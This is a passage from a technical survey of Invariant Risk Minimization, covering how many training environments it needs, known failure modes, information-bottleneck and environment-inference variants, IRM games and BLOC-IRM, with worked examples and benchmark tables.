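With 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives 20 − 10 + 2 = 12 environments. The formal definition of general position requires more than this number, so strictly the theorem needs 13. At rank 1 the formula gives 39. Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that higher ranks need fewer environments, because such representations also discard less information. But one can't simply choose a high rank, because a representation of rank 20 keeps everything, including the spurious features, and then usually no classifier is optimal in every environment.

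*Invariant Risk Minimization* also proves that, for any fixed values of E[Xε], almost every choice of the matrices E[XXᵀ] satisfies general position. But real environments don't differ in arbitrary ways. In the three-variable example, only the variance σ² changes. For any rule that uses X₁ alone, the vectors qₑ are then multiples of each other, so they span at most one dimension however many values of σ² there are, while the theorem requires two. IRM's main theorem therefore doesn't cover the example that motivated the method, although the IRM problem still selects the causal rule there.

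IRM can also work with far fewer environments than the theorem requires. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on eight variants of a larger version of the example, with ten causes and ten effects of the label, using 1,000 samples from three environments with noise levels of 0.2, 2 and 5. In some variants, the learner received only a scrambled mixture of the inputs. In some, a hidden variable influenced the causes, the label and the effects, which violates the theorem's assumption about the noise. IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most variables, so it gave little weight to the effects but also missed the causes.

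Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. They believe that two environments are often enough because, in many problems, only the true invariance gives the same average label for each feature value in both. This is a conjecture, and practitioners cannot use it to check whether two environments are enough for a particular dataset.

### Spurious features that look stable together

Theorem 9 leaves open what happens with too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answered this for a model of classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They also objected that the theorem gives no guarantee about the solution of the IRM objective, because it does not connect the rank of Φ to that objective. Their second objection was that the number of environments the theorem requires grows with the number of inputs, which for an image is the number of pixels,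 even if a few underlying features generate the whole image.

In the model, the label is +1 or −1 and the features are Gaussian. For a given label, the stable features have the same mean in every environment. There are also dₑ spurious features, whose means and variance depend on the environment. The input can be any one-to-one function of all these features, so they can in principle be recovered from it. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments.

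When the input is a linear function of the features and the number of training environments, E, is greater than the dimension of the spurious features, dₑ, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. In the same linear setting, if E is at most dₑ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best stable predictor, so minimising the IRM objective favours that representation.

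For example, suppose there are two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. For cows, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean 3 for cows, mean −3 for camels and variance 2 in both environments, so its relation to the label is the same in both. A classifier that uses only this sum is correct about 98% of the time in training. In a new environment where both means are −1 for cows and 1 for camels, it is correct about 8% of the time.

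A third training environment where both features have mean 2 for cows would expose the problem, because their sum would then have mean 4. No other combination of the two features is stable across all three environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor, so optimising the objective can select it over the intended solution. This requires the spurious signal to be strong enough, which is more likely when there are far fewer environments than spurious features.

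With ten stable and ten spurious features, Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is 11 environments, slightly below the 13 that Theorem 9 requires, although their result is for classification and Theorem 9 is for regression. The threshold is also consistent with IRM's success on Coloured MNIST, which has one spurious feature and two training environments. Nobody knows how many spurious features ordinary photographs have, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number to be much larger than the number of environments anyone collects.

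### Nonlinear representations

The features of a photograph are not linear functions of its pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would remove a degree of freedom in the nonlinear case too, but they could not find a suitable version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong. They construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but is not:

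1. For each training environment and label, draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features, large enough to contain almost all the samples.
2. For inputs inside the balls, let the representation pass on only the stable features.
3. For inputs outside the balls, let it pass on the spurious features as well, and use them as ERM would.

In high dimensions, few samples fall outside even fairly tight balls. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, a typical sample is about 32 units from its mean. By the theorem's bound, fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls outside balls with a radius of 39. The IRMv1 penalty on this predictor shrinks with the square of the share of samples outside the balls, so it is practically zero.

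In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate is above 97%.

This result shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. A network would have to learn a switch that affects almost none of its training examples, and there is little reason to expect gradient descent to produce one. Still, no amount of realistic training data could distinguish this predictor from the right one. The problem affects any method that judges a predictor by its behaviour on the training data, not only IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives, including penalties on the variance of the training risks.

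They add that if the training environments covered the space of possible environments well enough to prevent this, ERM or worst-case training should do as well as IRM. This is less clear when a spurious feature has only a few possible values. In Coloured MNIST, both colours occur with every digit in training, so no test image has an unfamiliar combination of features that could trigger a switch. ERM still fails because the test environment differs in how often the combinations occur.

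### Unfamiliar feature values in classification

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that a classifier can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when everything is linear. Suppose the label depends on which side of a boundary the stable features fall, perhaps with some labels flipped at random at a fixed rate. If the training examples leave a gap around the boundary, a slightly tilted boundary would have produced the same labels. No algorithm can tell which boundary is right, and some new environment will contain examples that the two boundaries classify differently.

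Ahuja and colleagues prove that, if such a gap exists and the stable features are bounded in training, every deterministic algorithm does worse than the best possible rule in some environment. Regression doesn't have this problem, because its numeric labels determine the slope as well as which side of the boundary a point falls on. For classification, one therefore has to assume that the stable features take no new values in new environments (technically, that their supports overlap).

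Even under this assumption, ERM and IRM can still fail because of the spurious features. Take a stable feature X₁ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label equal X₁. A spurious feature X₂ equals X₁ with a probability p above one half that differs between environments. Consider the rules that predict 1 when

a(X₁ − ½) + b(X₂ − ½) ≥ 0.

Whenever a is larger than the absolute value of b, the rule makes no errors in any of these environments. Under zero–one loss, which counts errors, it is then optimal in all of them and satisfies the IRM constraint, even if b is not zero. Adding environments doesn't change this. The dependence on X₂ is harmless if X₂ is always 0 or 1, but with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the rule wrongly labels an input with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 5 as 1.

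More generally, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if new environments contain only familiar combinations of stable and spurious features, and that both fail if the spurious features can take new values. These results apply when the stable features are "fully informative", meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once they are known. In the original Coloured MNIST, the stable feature, shape, is only partially informative, because colour follows the flipped labels and so adds information about them.

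Ahuja and colleagues think that most human-labelled datasets are fully informative, because an annotator labels a picture of a cow by looking at the cow, not the grass. An exception is a picture so blurred that the annotator has to guess from the background. If they are right, the IRM constraint adds little on many standard image benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues had similarly written that when some predictor has zero error in every environment, it makes sense to use ERM to find it, although this would take data from many environments.

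### Adding an information bottleneck

The remedy from Ahuja and colleagues uses the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep as little information about the input as it can while still predicting the label. Their method considers the invariant predictors whose training risk is below some threshold and chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy. In the example above with p = 0.9, a representation that keeps both features has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, and one that keeps either feature alone has 1 bit. Only keeping X₁ alone gives both the lower entropy and zero error.

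The information bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label is a function of two stable bits plus noise, and a spurious bit matches the label more often than that function does. Predicting from the spurious bit is both simpler and more accurate, so the bottleneck favours it, and only the invariance constraint rules it out.

In practice, IB-IRM adds the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 loss as a second penalty. Limiting the variance also limits the entropy, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. IB-ERM is the same method without the invariance penalty. The ideal form of IB-IRM provably generalises both when the stable features are fully informative and when they are only partially informative. In the first case, the proof assumes that the stable features take no new values in new environments and that the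 spurious features in training are a linear function of the stable ones plus noise. In the second, it covers linear regression with more than 2d environments in general position.

The bottleneck can also speed up learning. In the example with p = 0.9, gradient descent on ERM eventually removes the weight on X₂, but very slowly. By the time IB-ERM has reduced that weight to 0.001 of the weight on X₁, the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09.

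They compared the four methods on synthetic tests designed by Aubin and colleagues. The first row of the table gives mean squared error, and the other rows give the share of wrong labels. The last column gives results for a model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

| Test | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | No spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, partially informative | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
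| Classification, fully informative | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classification, fully informative | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Classification, partially informative | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Classification, partially informative | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The results mostly fit the theory. On the fully informative test, IRM does no better than ERM, and using six environments doesn't help. On the partially informative test, going from three environments to six cuts IRM's error from 0.48 to 0.14. However, IB-IRM, which Ahuja and colleagues recommend when one doesn't know which setting applies, fails on the fully informative test with six environments. They suggest that better tuning would put more weight on the bottleneck when discussing a similar shortfall on an image dataset, but that balance is hard to tune without data from the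 test environment.

### How a bad split destroys the invariance

The results so far assume that the environments are given, but in practice someone has to decide what counts as an environment. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't work because both halves have the same distribution, so every feature looks stable and the IRM objective doesn't favour a different predictor from ERM's.

Splitting the data on a recorded variable creates differences between environments, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance being sought. In the three-variable example, suppose σ² is 10 and the pooled data are split by the sign of X₂, which is an effect of the label. The average of Y when X₁ = 0 is 0 in the full data, about 2.4 in the half with positive X₂, and about −2.4 in the other half. The causal feature now has a different relation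 to the label in each half, so the exact IRM constraint rules it out, even though the causal mechanism has not changed.

Variables such as the place or date of collection are usually safer for defining environments, because the label rarely influences them. They can still be unsuitable if the way labels are determined varies with them. For example, if two hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the same lung can be labelled differently in each, and no single classifier is best for both, even if it uses the correct anatomical features.

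### Inferring the environments from the data

Many datasets don't record anything that could serve as an environment. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021), Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed a way to infer environments from the data. They train an ordinary reference model, look for the division of the data that maximises this model's IRMv1 penalty, then train an invariant model on that division. In a two-class problem, the resulting split roughly separates the examples the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong.

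This works well on data like the original Coloured MNIST, where the reference model predicts from colour. The split then puts the examples where colour predicts the label correctly in one environment and those where it doesn't in the other, while shape is equally accurate in both. Colour's accuracy therefore differs much more between these environments than between the original ones.

Now suppose shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour 77.5%. The reference model predicts mainly from shape, so the split separates the examples where shape is right from those where it is wrong. Colour has the same accuracy in both environments, so an invariant learner would choose it. The method therefore helps when ordinary training relies on the spurious feature, but can do harm when ordinary training already relies on the right one.

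*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proved that one cannot learn invariance from pooled data without a partition into environments or some other information or assumption. For example, if two features predict the label with accuracies of 75% and 85% in the pooled data, the first could be stable across environments while the second varies, or the other way round. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so more of them or a cleverer algorithm would not distinguish the two.

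One proposal is to supply auxiliary variables, such as the time or place at which each example was collected, and learn from them how to split the training data into environments. These variables must meet the same requirements as a manual split. The relation between each spurious feature and the label must vary with them, while the relation between the stable features and the label must stay the same.

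### Information channels as environments

In *Against All Likelihood*, which is about truth in language models, David Lopez-Paz, one of the creators of IRM, accepts that there is no fixed recipe for choosing environments. He proposes that different information channels can serve as environments. If a training corpus repeats often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, a model trained to predict likely text will repeat the claim. A person would also want to find it in newspapers and encyclopaedias and hear it from teachers and friends. If only the biggest source makes the claim and all the others contradict it, it is sensible to conclude that the biggest source is wrong.

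Lopez-Paz concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM improved on ERM. He partly blames the labels, since a class label contains only a few bits of information and reveals little about which features a model used. A language model can write out its reasoning, which might reveal, for example, that it classified a bird as a waterbird only because there was water in the picture. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

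He sketches a procedure for using this when a model answers a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and use that as the final answer.
4. Optionally, train the model on the result.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives could be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. This method varies the prompt, whereas a majority vote uses repeated answers to the same prompt. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. With too many perspectives, the common part may be too vague to be useful.

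The proposal includes no experiments and needs the same assumptions as IRM. A model can generate any number of perspectives, but they are not independent sources. As Lopez-Paz acknowledges, they can expose errors caused by how a question is framed, but an error that runs through the whole training corpus would persist across all of them. He suggests also using other models, retrieved documents or experiments as environments. The same weakness affects human channels, since a false story that every newspaper copied from one agency would look invariant.

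Lopez-Paz suggests using invariance to decide what a continually updated model should learn from new data, but warns against treating periods of time as environments, because the model would discard whatever is new. Unrelated groups of users would be better environments.

### The claim that IRM recovers causal features

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) makes a much stronger claim for IRM. He states in Proposition 3.2 that when data come from a structural causal model with "sufficient environment diversity", any solution of the IRM problem yields a representation containing all the information in the causal features.

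The main difficulty is that Fokoué does not say how many environments are "sufficient". He also does not restrict the representation to be linear. His proof cites "Theorem 1" of the IRM paper, but that paper has no theorem with that number. The closest result is Theorem 9, which covers only the linear case and requires both a minimum number of environments and general position. For nonlinear representations, the construction from Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that a near-zero penalty guarantees little outside the training data. The proposition also does not specify how to choose the environments, and Fokoué lists both their number and their construction as open problems.

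Fokoué's main practical example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, one with higher-resolution equipment. He states that IRM would identify the anatomy as causal and the resolution as spurious. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, two environments are enough only if there is a single spurious feature, but two hospitals are likely to differ in many other ways, including patient age, which Fokoué also mentions.

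Fokoué's simulations also do not test the claim, because none of them runs IRM. In one, a spurious correlation changes sign between training and test, and ERM's error rises about eighteenfold. The error of a causally adjusted predictor rises by only 6%, but Fokoué gave that predictor the confounding variable as an extra input. In another, modelled on Coloured MNIST, the causal predictor keeps an accuracy of about 85% because he gives it only the shape feature. These simulations support the view that stable features are valuable once someone has identified them, but they do not test whether IRM can identify them.

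Even if IRM finds the stable features, they need not be causes. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a model in which the label generates the stable features, and they point out that the data would look the same if the causation ran the other way. Similarly, in Fokoué's first simulation, the input he calls causal is a noisy measurement of the hidden variable that actually influences the label. The input predicts the label reliably as long as the measurement process stays the same. But changing the measurement would not change the label, and the prediction would be useless in an environment where the instrument is broken.

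## Invariance as the equilibrium of a game between environments

IRMv1's penalty is easy to compute but can be zero for predictors that are not invariant. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) replaced the penalty with a game between the environments. They proved that, for a broad class of classifiers, the game's equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. The game has no penalty weight to set, and the classifiers can be nonlinear.

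### The ensemble game

The players are the training environments. Before play starts, the learner picks a representation Φ, which all the players share. Each environment e then chooses a classifier wₑ from a set H of permitted classifiers, and the model predicts with the average of their outputs,

w̄(z) = (1/E)·Σₑ wₑ(z),

where E is the number of environments and z = Φ(x) stands for the features of an input x. The loss of environment e is Rₑ(w̄∘Φ), the risk of the whole model on that environment's data. Each environment therefore controls only one of the E classifiers, but its loss depends on all of them.

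*Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) points out that the model averages the classifiers' predictions, not their weights. In classification, these predictions are scores for the classes, and the model turns the averaged scores into probabilities. Suppose one classifier scores "cow" 4 points above "camel" and another scores them equally. The average difference is 2, which gives "cow" a probability of 0.88. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities, 0.98 and 0.50, would instead give 0.74.

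A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a two-player example, suppose Φ gives every input the feature value 1, and each environment chooses a number by which its classifier multiplies that value. The model predicts the average of the two numbers. With squared error, the best prediction in an environment is the average label in that environment.

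Suppose the average label is 3 in both environments, and the model predicts the average of the two numbers they pick. If both pick 0, the model predicts 0, and either environment could lower its loss by switching to 6, which would raise the prediction to 3. So 0 and 0 is not an equilibrium. The pairs 5 and 1, 3 and 3, and −10 and 16 are all equilibria, because the prediction is already 3 and neither environment can improve on it. There are infinitely many equilibria, but they all give the same prediction.

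Now suppose the average labels are 3 and 5. Whatever number the second environment picks, the first can make the average of their two numbers 3, and the second can then change its number to make the average 5. So no pair of numbers is an equilibrium, just as no constant is the best prediction in both environments.

The players in this game can benefit from the same change. For example, if the average label is 3 in both environments, moving the prediction from 0 to 3 helps both players. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a different game, in which one player controls the representation and the other controls the multiplier on an invariance penalty. That game is zero-sum, and its solutions satisfy only "semi-Nash" equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

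The learner's choice of Φ completes the method. Among all representations and all equilibria on top of them, the learner looks for the combination with the lowest total training risk:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over Φ and w₁, …, w_E,
subject to w₁, …, w_E being a Nash equilibrium given Φ.

*Invariant Language Modeling* describes the equilibrium as a solution to the IRM objective, a stronger claim than Ahuja and colleagues proved. An equilibrium satisfies IRM's constraint, but a solution must also have the lowest risk of all the predictors that satisfy it.

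### Why equilibria and invariant predictors coincide

For any Φ, the classifiers w₁, …, w_E form a Nash equilibrium if and only if their average is optimal on top of Φ in every environment (Theorem 1 of the games paper). The theorem assumes that H has affine closure, meaning that adding two classifiers in H, or multiplying one by any number, gives another classifier in H.

The proof has two halves. For the first, suppose that w is optimal in every environment, and give the environments any classifiers in H whose average is w (they could all have w). If one environment changes its classifier, the new average is still in H. No classifier in H has a lower risk in that environment than w, so the change cannot lower the environment's risk. The classifiers therefore form an equilibrium.

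For the second half, start from an equilibrium with average w̄, and suppose that some w′ in H had a lower risk than w̄ in environment e. That environment could switch its own classifier to

E·w′ − (the sum of the other environments' classifiers),

which is in H by affine closure. All the classifiers would then add up to E·w′, so their average would be w′ and environment e would have a lower loss. This cannot happen at an equilibrium, so no such w′ exists, and w̄ is optimal in every environment.

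The second half holds because each environment can move the average to any classifier in H, whatever the others have chosen. If no environment can gain by doing so, the average must already be the best classifier in H for each of them.

Since the two sets are the same, minimising the total risk over equilibria gives the same answer as the full IRM problem. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the original IRM paper's guarantee for linear models also applies to the game. The known failures of the full problem carry over too. For example, if the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky vary between two environments but their sum looks stable, a classifier based on the sum is also an equilibrium.

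The equivalence also depends on which classifiers H contains. Kamath and colleagues note that each choice of representations and classifiers defines its own set of invariant predictors. If Φ outputs the false predictor from their two-bit example, leaving that output unchanged is an equilibrium when the classifiers can only rescale it, but not when they can adjust each output value separately. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* says that the separate classifiers remove IRMv1's restriction to linear ones. The game permits nonlinear classifiers, but it excludes this false solution only if H contains suitable ones.

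### Affine closure and neural networks

Linear classifiers satisfy affine closure, since the sum of two linear functions is linear. Kernel methods and boosted ensembles with no limit on the number of component models also satisfy it. Neural networks of a fixed size do not, because if two environments each have a network with one layer of 100 hidden units, their average generally needs 200 hidden units.

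This affects both halves of the proof. To move the average to w′, the first environment needs the classifier 2w′ − w₂, which must produce twice the desired output and cancel the other network's contribution. A 100-unit network usually cannot do both, so the environments could be stuck at an average that is not optimal for either. Conversely, a predictor could be the best 100-unit network in every environment without being an equilibrium, because changing one classifier could produce a better 200-unit average.

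Ahuja and colleagues list ReLU networks of arbitrary depth among the classes that satisfy the condition (ReLU is a common type of network unit that outputs zero for negative inputs). In their appendix, however, they explain that they can show this only approximately:

1. On a bounded range of inputs, such networks can approximate any integrable function to within any average error ε.
2. For some losses, a change in the score changes the loss by at most L times as much. With two classes, cross-entropy has this property with L = 1.
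3. Replacing a function by its approximation therefore changes the risk by at most Lε.
4. So if an environment could lower its loss by switching to some function outside H, it could also do so by switching to a network that is close enough to that function.

The argument relies on networks of unlimited depth, but in practice each environment has a network of fixed size. The theorem therefore describes an idealised version of the game, and it gives no bound on how far a real equilibrium may be from an invariant predictor.

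### What a fixed representation can achieve

Theorem 2 appears to make the method much simpler. By this theorem, the learner can fix the representation at the identity, which passes on the input unchanged, and still recover every invariant predictor obtainable with the other permitted representations. Ahuja and colleagues use this result to motivate F-IRM, the version of their training algorithm with a fixed representation. The other version, V-IRM, trains the representation as well.

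The theorem assumes that every permitted representation Φ is bijective, so its features determine the input exactly. It also requires Φ to be smooth enough that integrable classifiers remain integrable when rewritten in terms of the features. Any function f of the input can then be written as (f∘Φ⁻¹)∘Φ, so classifiers on top of Φ can make the same predictions as classifiers that see the input directly. The best predictor in each environment is therefore the same whether the classifiers use Φ or the input itself.

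But a bijective representation discards nothing, and IRM was meant to find a representation that discards the spurious features. If Φ keeps the whole input, an invariant predictor must make optimal use of all the features, including the spurious ones, in every environment. Coloured MNIST has no such predictor. When shape and colour point to different labels, shape is right 43% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second, so the best prediction from both features differs between the two.

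Theorem 2 also assumes that at least one invariant predictor exists under the permitted representations, so it does not apply to Coloured MNIST. F-IRM nevertheless relied on colour much less than ERM in experiments on that dataset, and the explanation has to come from how training proceeds.

In the appendix, Ahuja and colleagues make a stronger claim about data in which the label equals a function g of its causes plus noise. They argue that the game with the identity representation recovers g. To prove this, they expand the squared error of a competing predictor and drop the term that multiplies the noise by the difference between g and that predictor. This step is valid if the noise is independent of every feature the competing predictor uses, but they assume only that it is independent of the causes. An effect of the label also depends on the noise. In the three-variable example, X₂ is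 an effect of the label, and using it along with X₁ gives a much lower training error than the causal rule. The causal rule is therefore not optimal on top of the identity representation, so by Theorem 1 it is not an equilibrium.

The same model supports a weaker claim. If Φ passes on only the causes, and H contains g, then g is the best classifier in every environment under squared error. An equilibrium then exists, and any classifiers in H that average to g form an equilibrium.

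### When the game has no equilibrium

In *Linear Regression Games* (2020), Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, three of the original authors, worked out exactly when an equilibrium exists for linear regression with two environments and the identity representation. Each environment chooses a vector of coefficients with no limit on its size. The model adds the two vectors instead of averaging them, which does not affect whether an equilibrium exists.

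Let w₁* and w₂* be the least-squares solutions in the two environments, and assume that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The first environment can improve its choice unless w₁ + w₂ = w₁*, and the second can improve its choice unless w₁ + w₂ = w₂*. Both equations can hold only if w₁* = w₂*. This is Proposition 1: if the two solutions are equal, every pair of vectors that adds up to them is an equilibrium, and if they differ, the game has no pure equilibrium. (An equilibrium is "pure" if each player makes a definite choice instead of drawing one at random.)

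In the three-variable example, the least-squares coefficients on X₁ and X₂ differ between the two environments, so there is no equilibrium. There is also no invariant predictor on top of the identity representation. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since the two sets it equates are both empty.

The two solutions agree when the data contain no effects of the label and no hidden variables that influence both the label and the features. *Linear Regression Games* notes that ERM should also do well in that case. So with the identity representation and unlimited coefficients, the linear game tends to have an equilibrium only when ERM should already be good enough.

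The game therefore relies on the learner to find a representation that removes the spurious features, but the existence of an equilibrium gives little help in the search. With the representation (X₁, cX₂) in the three-variable example, an equilibrium exists at c = 0 and gives the causal rule. For any other c, however small, the least-squares solutions differ and no equilibrium exists. The penalty that led to IRMv1 shrinks smoothly as c approaches zero, so it can guide the search toward c = 0. Whether an equilibrium exists gives no such guidance, and V-IRM instead adjusts the representation to lower the total training risk of the classifiers' current average, even if they have not reached an equilibrium.

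### Bounded classifiers

One way to guarantee an equilibrium is to restrict the classifiers' weights. Theorem 3 of the games paper assumes that the classifiers are linear, that their weights lie in a closed, bounded and convex set with a non-empty interior, such as a box, and that the losses are convex and continuous in the weights. A pure equilibrium then exists for any representation. This follows from Gérard Debreu's theorem on games in which each player chooses from such a set and has a payoff that is continuous and concave in its own choice.

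However, an equilibrium of the bounded game need not be invariant. Suppose each environment in the game with average labels 3 and 5 must pick a number between −10 and 10. If the first picks −4 and the second picks 10, the model predicts their average, 3. This is optimal for the first environment, but the second would have to pick 14 to raise the prediction to 5, which is above the limit. Neither environment can do better by changing only its own number, so this is an equilibrium even though the prediction is not optimal for the second.

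Bounded classifiers do not satisfy affine closure, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them directly. By Theorem 3, the equilibrium is still invariant if every environment's weights lie in the interior of the permitted set. The limits then do not restrict small changes to the weights, so each environment's choice is the best among all nearby ones. Since the loss is convex, that choice is also the best among all linear classifiers, which do satisfy affine closure.

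A lemma in *Linear Regression Games* shows how restrictive this condition is. In the two-environment regression game, if the least-squares solutions differ, every equilibrium has at least one environment's coefficients at the boundary. If both environments' coefficients were inside their bounds, the equilibrium would also be an equilibrium of the unbounded game, which has none. So when a spurious feature makes the least-squares solutions differ between environments, Theorem 3 still guarantees an equilibrium but no longer an invariant predictor. The bounded solution can still depend less on the spurious feature than the ERM solution does, but showing this requires a separate argument.

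For neural networks with bounded weights, Ahuja and colleagues prove only that a mixed equilibrium exists, in which each environment chooses a probability distribution over its network's weights. They do not show that such an equilibrium is invariant, and Theorem 1 does not cover it because the theorem assumes that each environment chooses a single predictor.

### Separate classifiers and consensus

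Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, question whether the game can learn an invariant predictor. IRM trains a single classifier to suit every environment, whereas the game gives each environment its own classifier and predicts with the whole ensemble. They propose requiring the classifiers to agree.

Theorem 1 resolves most of this objection because it concerns the average, not the individual classifiers. The average is a single function of the features, and the model uses it in every environment. The prediction of 3 is therefore just as invariant when the environments choose 5 and 1 as when both choose 3. Under the theorem's assumptions, replacing every classifier in an equilibrium with the average leaves the predictions unchanged and gives another equilibrium.

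Keeping the classifiers separate has a practical drawback. Linear classifiers can be merged by averaging their weights, but nonlinear networks generally all have to be kept to make predictions. If training stops away from an equilibrium, the average is also not guaranteed to be optimal in any environment.

Agreement does not solve that second problem. In the first version of their method, Zhang and colleagues train each environment's classifier to minimise its own loss, average the classifiers, and train the representation to work well with the average. In the game, by contrast, each environment's loss depends on the average from the start. If the best classifiers differ, their average may not be optimal in any environment. In the three-variable example with both features, averaging gives X₁ a weight of 0.07 and X₂ 0.93, which is not the best choice in either environment. On Coloured MNIST,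 Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of the environments' losses at the averaged classifier stayed large throughout training, so the average was not optimal in either environment.

They therefore added a penalty on these gradients. The resulting method, BLOC-IRM (bi-level optimisation with consensus), repeats three steps:

1. Each environment's classifier takes one gradient step to reduce its own loss on that environment's data.
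2. The average of the updated classifiers replaces all of them.
3. The representation takes a gradient step to reduce the total loss of the averaged classifier plus a multiple of the squared gradients of each environment's loss with respect to that classifier.

*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) combines the same two ideas to also handle environments that arrive one after another, such as hospitals that contribute patient records in sequence. The method gives each environment its own copy of the classifier and penalises both the copy's distance from a shared classifier and the gradient of the environment's loss. The copies can therefore differ during training, while BLOC-IRM makes them equal at every step.

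Zhang and colleagues compared BLOC-IRM with ERM, the ensemble game and six other IRM methods on seven image datasets. The first four have a planted spurious feature, such as colour. In CelebA, the task is to detect smiles, and hair colour is the spurious feature. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and PACS combines four styles of image, such as cartoons and sketches. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over several test environments.

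| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Ensemble game | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 49.2 | 68.3 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 49.8 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| Coloured Object | 41.1 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 63.7 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.3 |

BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on every dataset and beat the ensemble game by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Its lead over ERM on VLCS and PACS was only about 0.4 points, roughly the size of the variation between runs. Three of the four test environments in those two datasets were also training environments (with new images), so these averages mostly measure performance in familiar environments.

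BLOC-IRM also adds a gradient penalty, so these results do not show that its gains come from agreement between the classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues kept the consensus step but replaced the penalty with the one from IRMv1, accuracy on Coloured MNIST fell to 67.1%, slightly below that of the ensemble game. With the penalty from risk extrapolation, it fell to 62.7%.

A comparison with IRMv0, which was also tested, supports the same conclusion. IRMv0 uses the same kind of gradient penalty with one shared classifier, so there are no separate predictions to reconcile, yet it reached only 62.4% on Coloured Object, compared with 66.0% for BLOC-IRM. The extra accuracy may come from letting each environment's classifier adapt before the representation changes, much as in meta-IRM. Running the ensemble game with the gradient penalty but with separate classifiers would test more directly whether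 consensus matters.

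## How taking turns acts on stable and spurious features

Theorem 1 equates the equilibria of the ensemble game with invariant predictors, but it gives no method for finding an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues knew of no procedure guaranteed to reach one in this kind of game, so they used the simplest procedure, best-response dynamics, which is standard in game theory. The players take turns, each minimising its own loss while the others' choices stay fixed. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, are trained in a similar way.

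### Best-response training step by step

Training repeats the following steps:

1. In F-IRM, leave the representation at the identity. In V-IRM, take a gradient step on the representation to reduce the total loss of the averaged classifier over all environments.
2. For each environment, compute the averaged classifier's loss on that environment's data, and take a gradient step on that environment's own classifier to reduce it.
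3. Recompute the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times before returning to step 1.

Training uses an ordinary loss, usually cross-entropy, with no penalty for violating invariance. So if training removes a spurious feature, the interaction between the separate classifiers must be the cause.

The procedure differs from textbook best-response dynamics because a single gradient step only moves a classifier towards its best response. The published pseudo-code also updates the average only after every environment has taken its step, so they all respond to the same old average. The paper's text, however, describes the environments as moving one after another, and its account of the experiments relies on that order.

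### The bounded linear game by hand

The two-environment regression game from *Linear Regression Games* can be solved exactly if each weight has fixed limits. As before, the model's weights are the sum of the two environments' weights. On its turn, each environment fully minimises its own loss.

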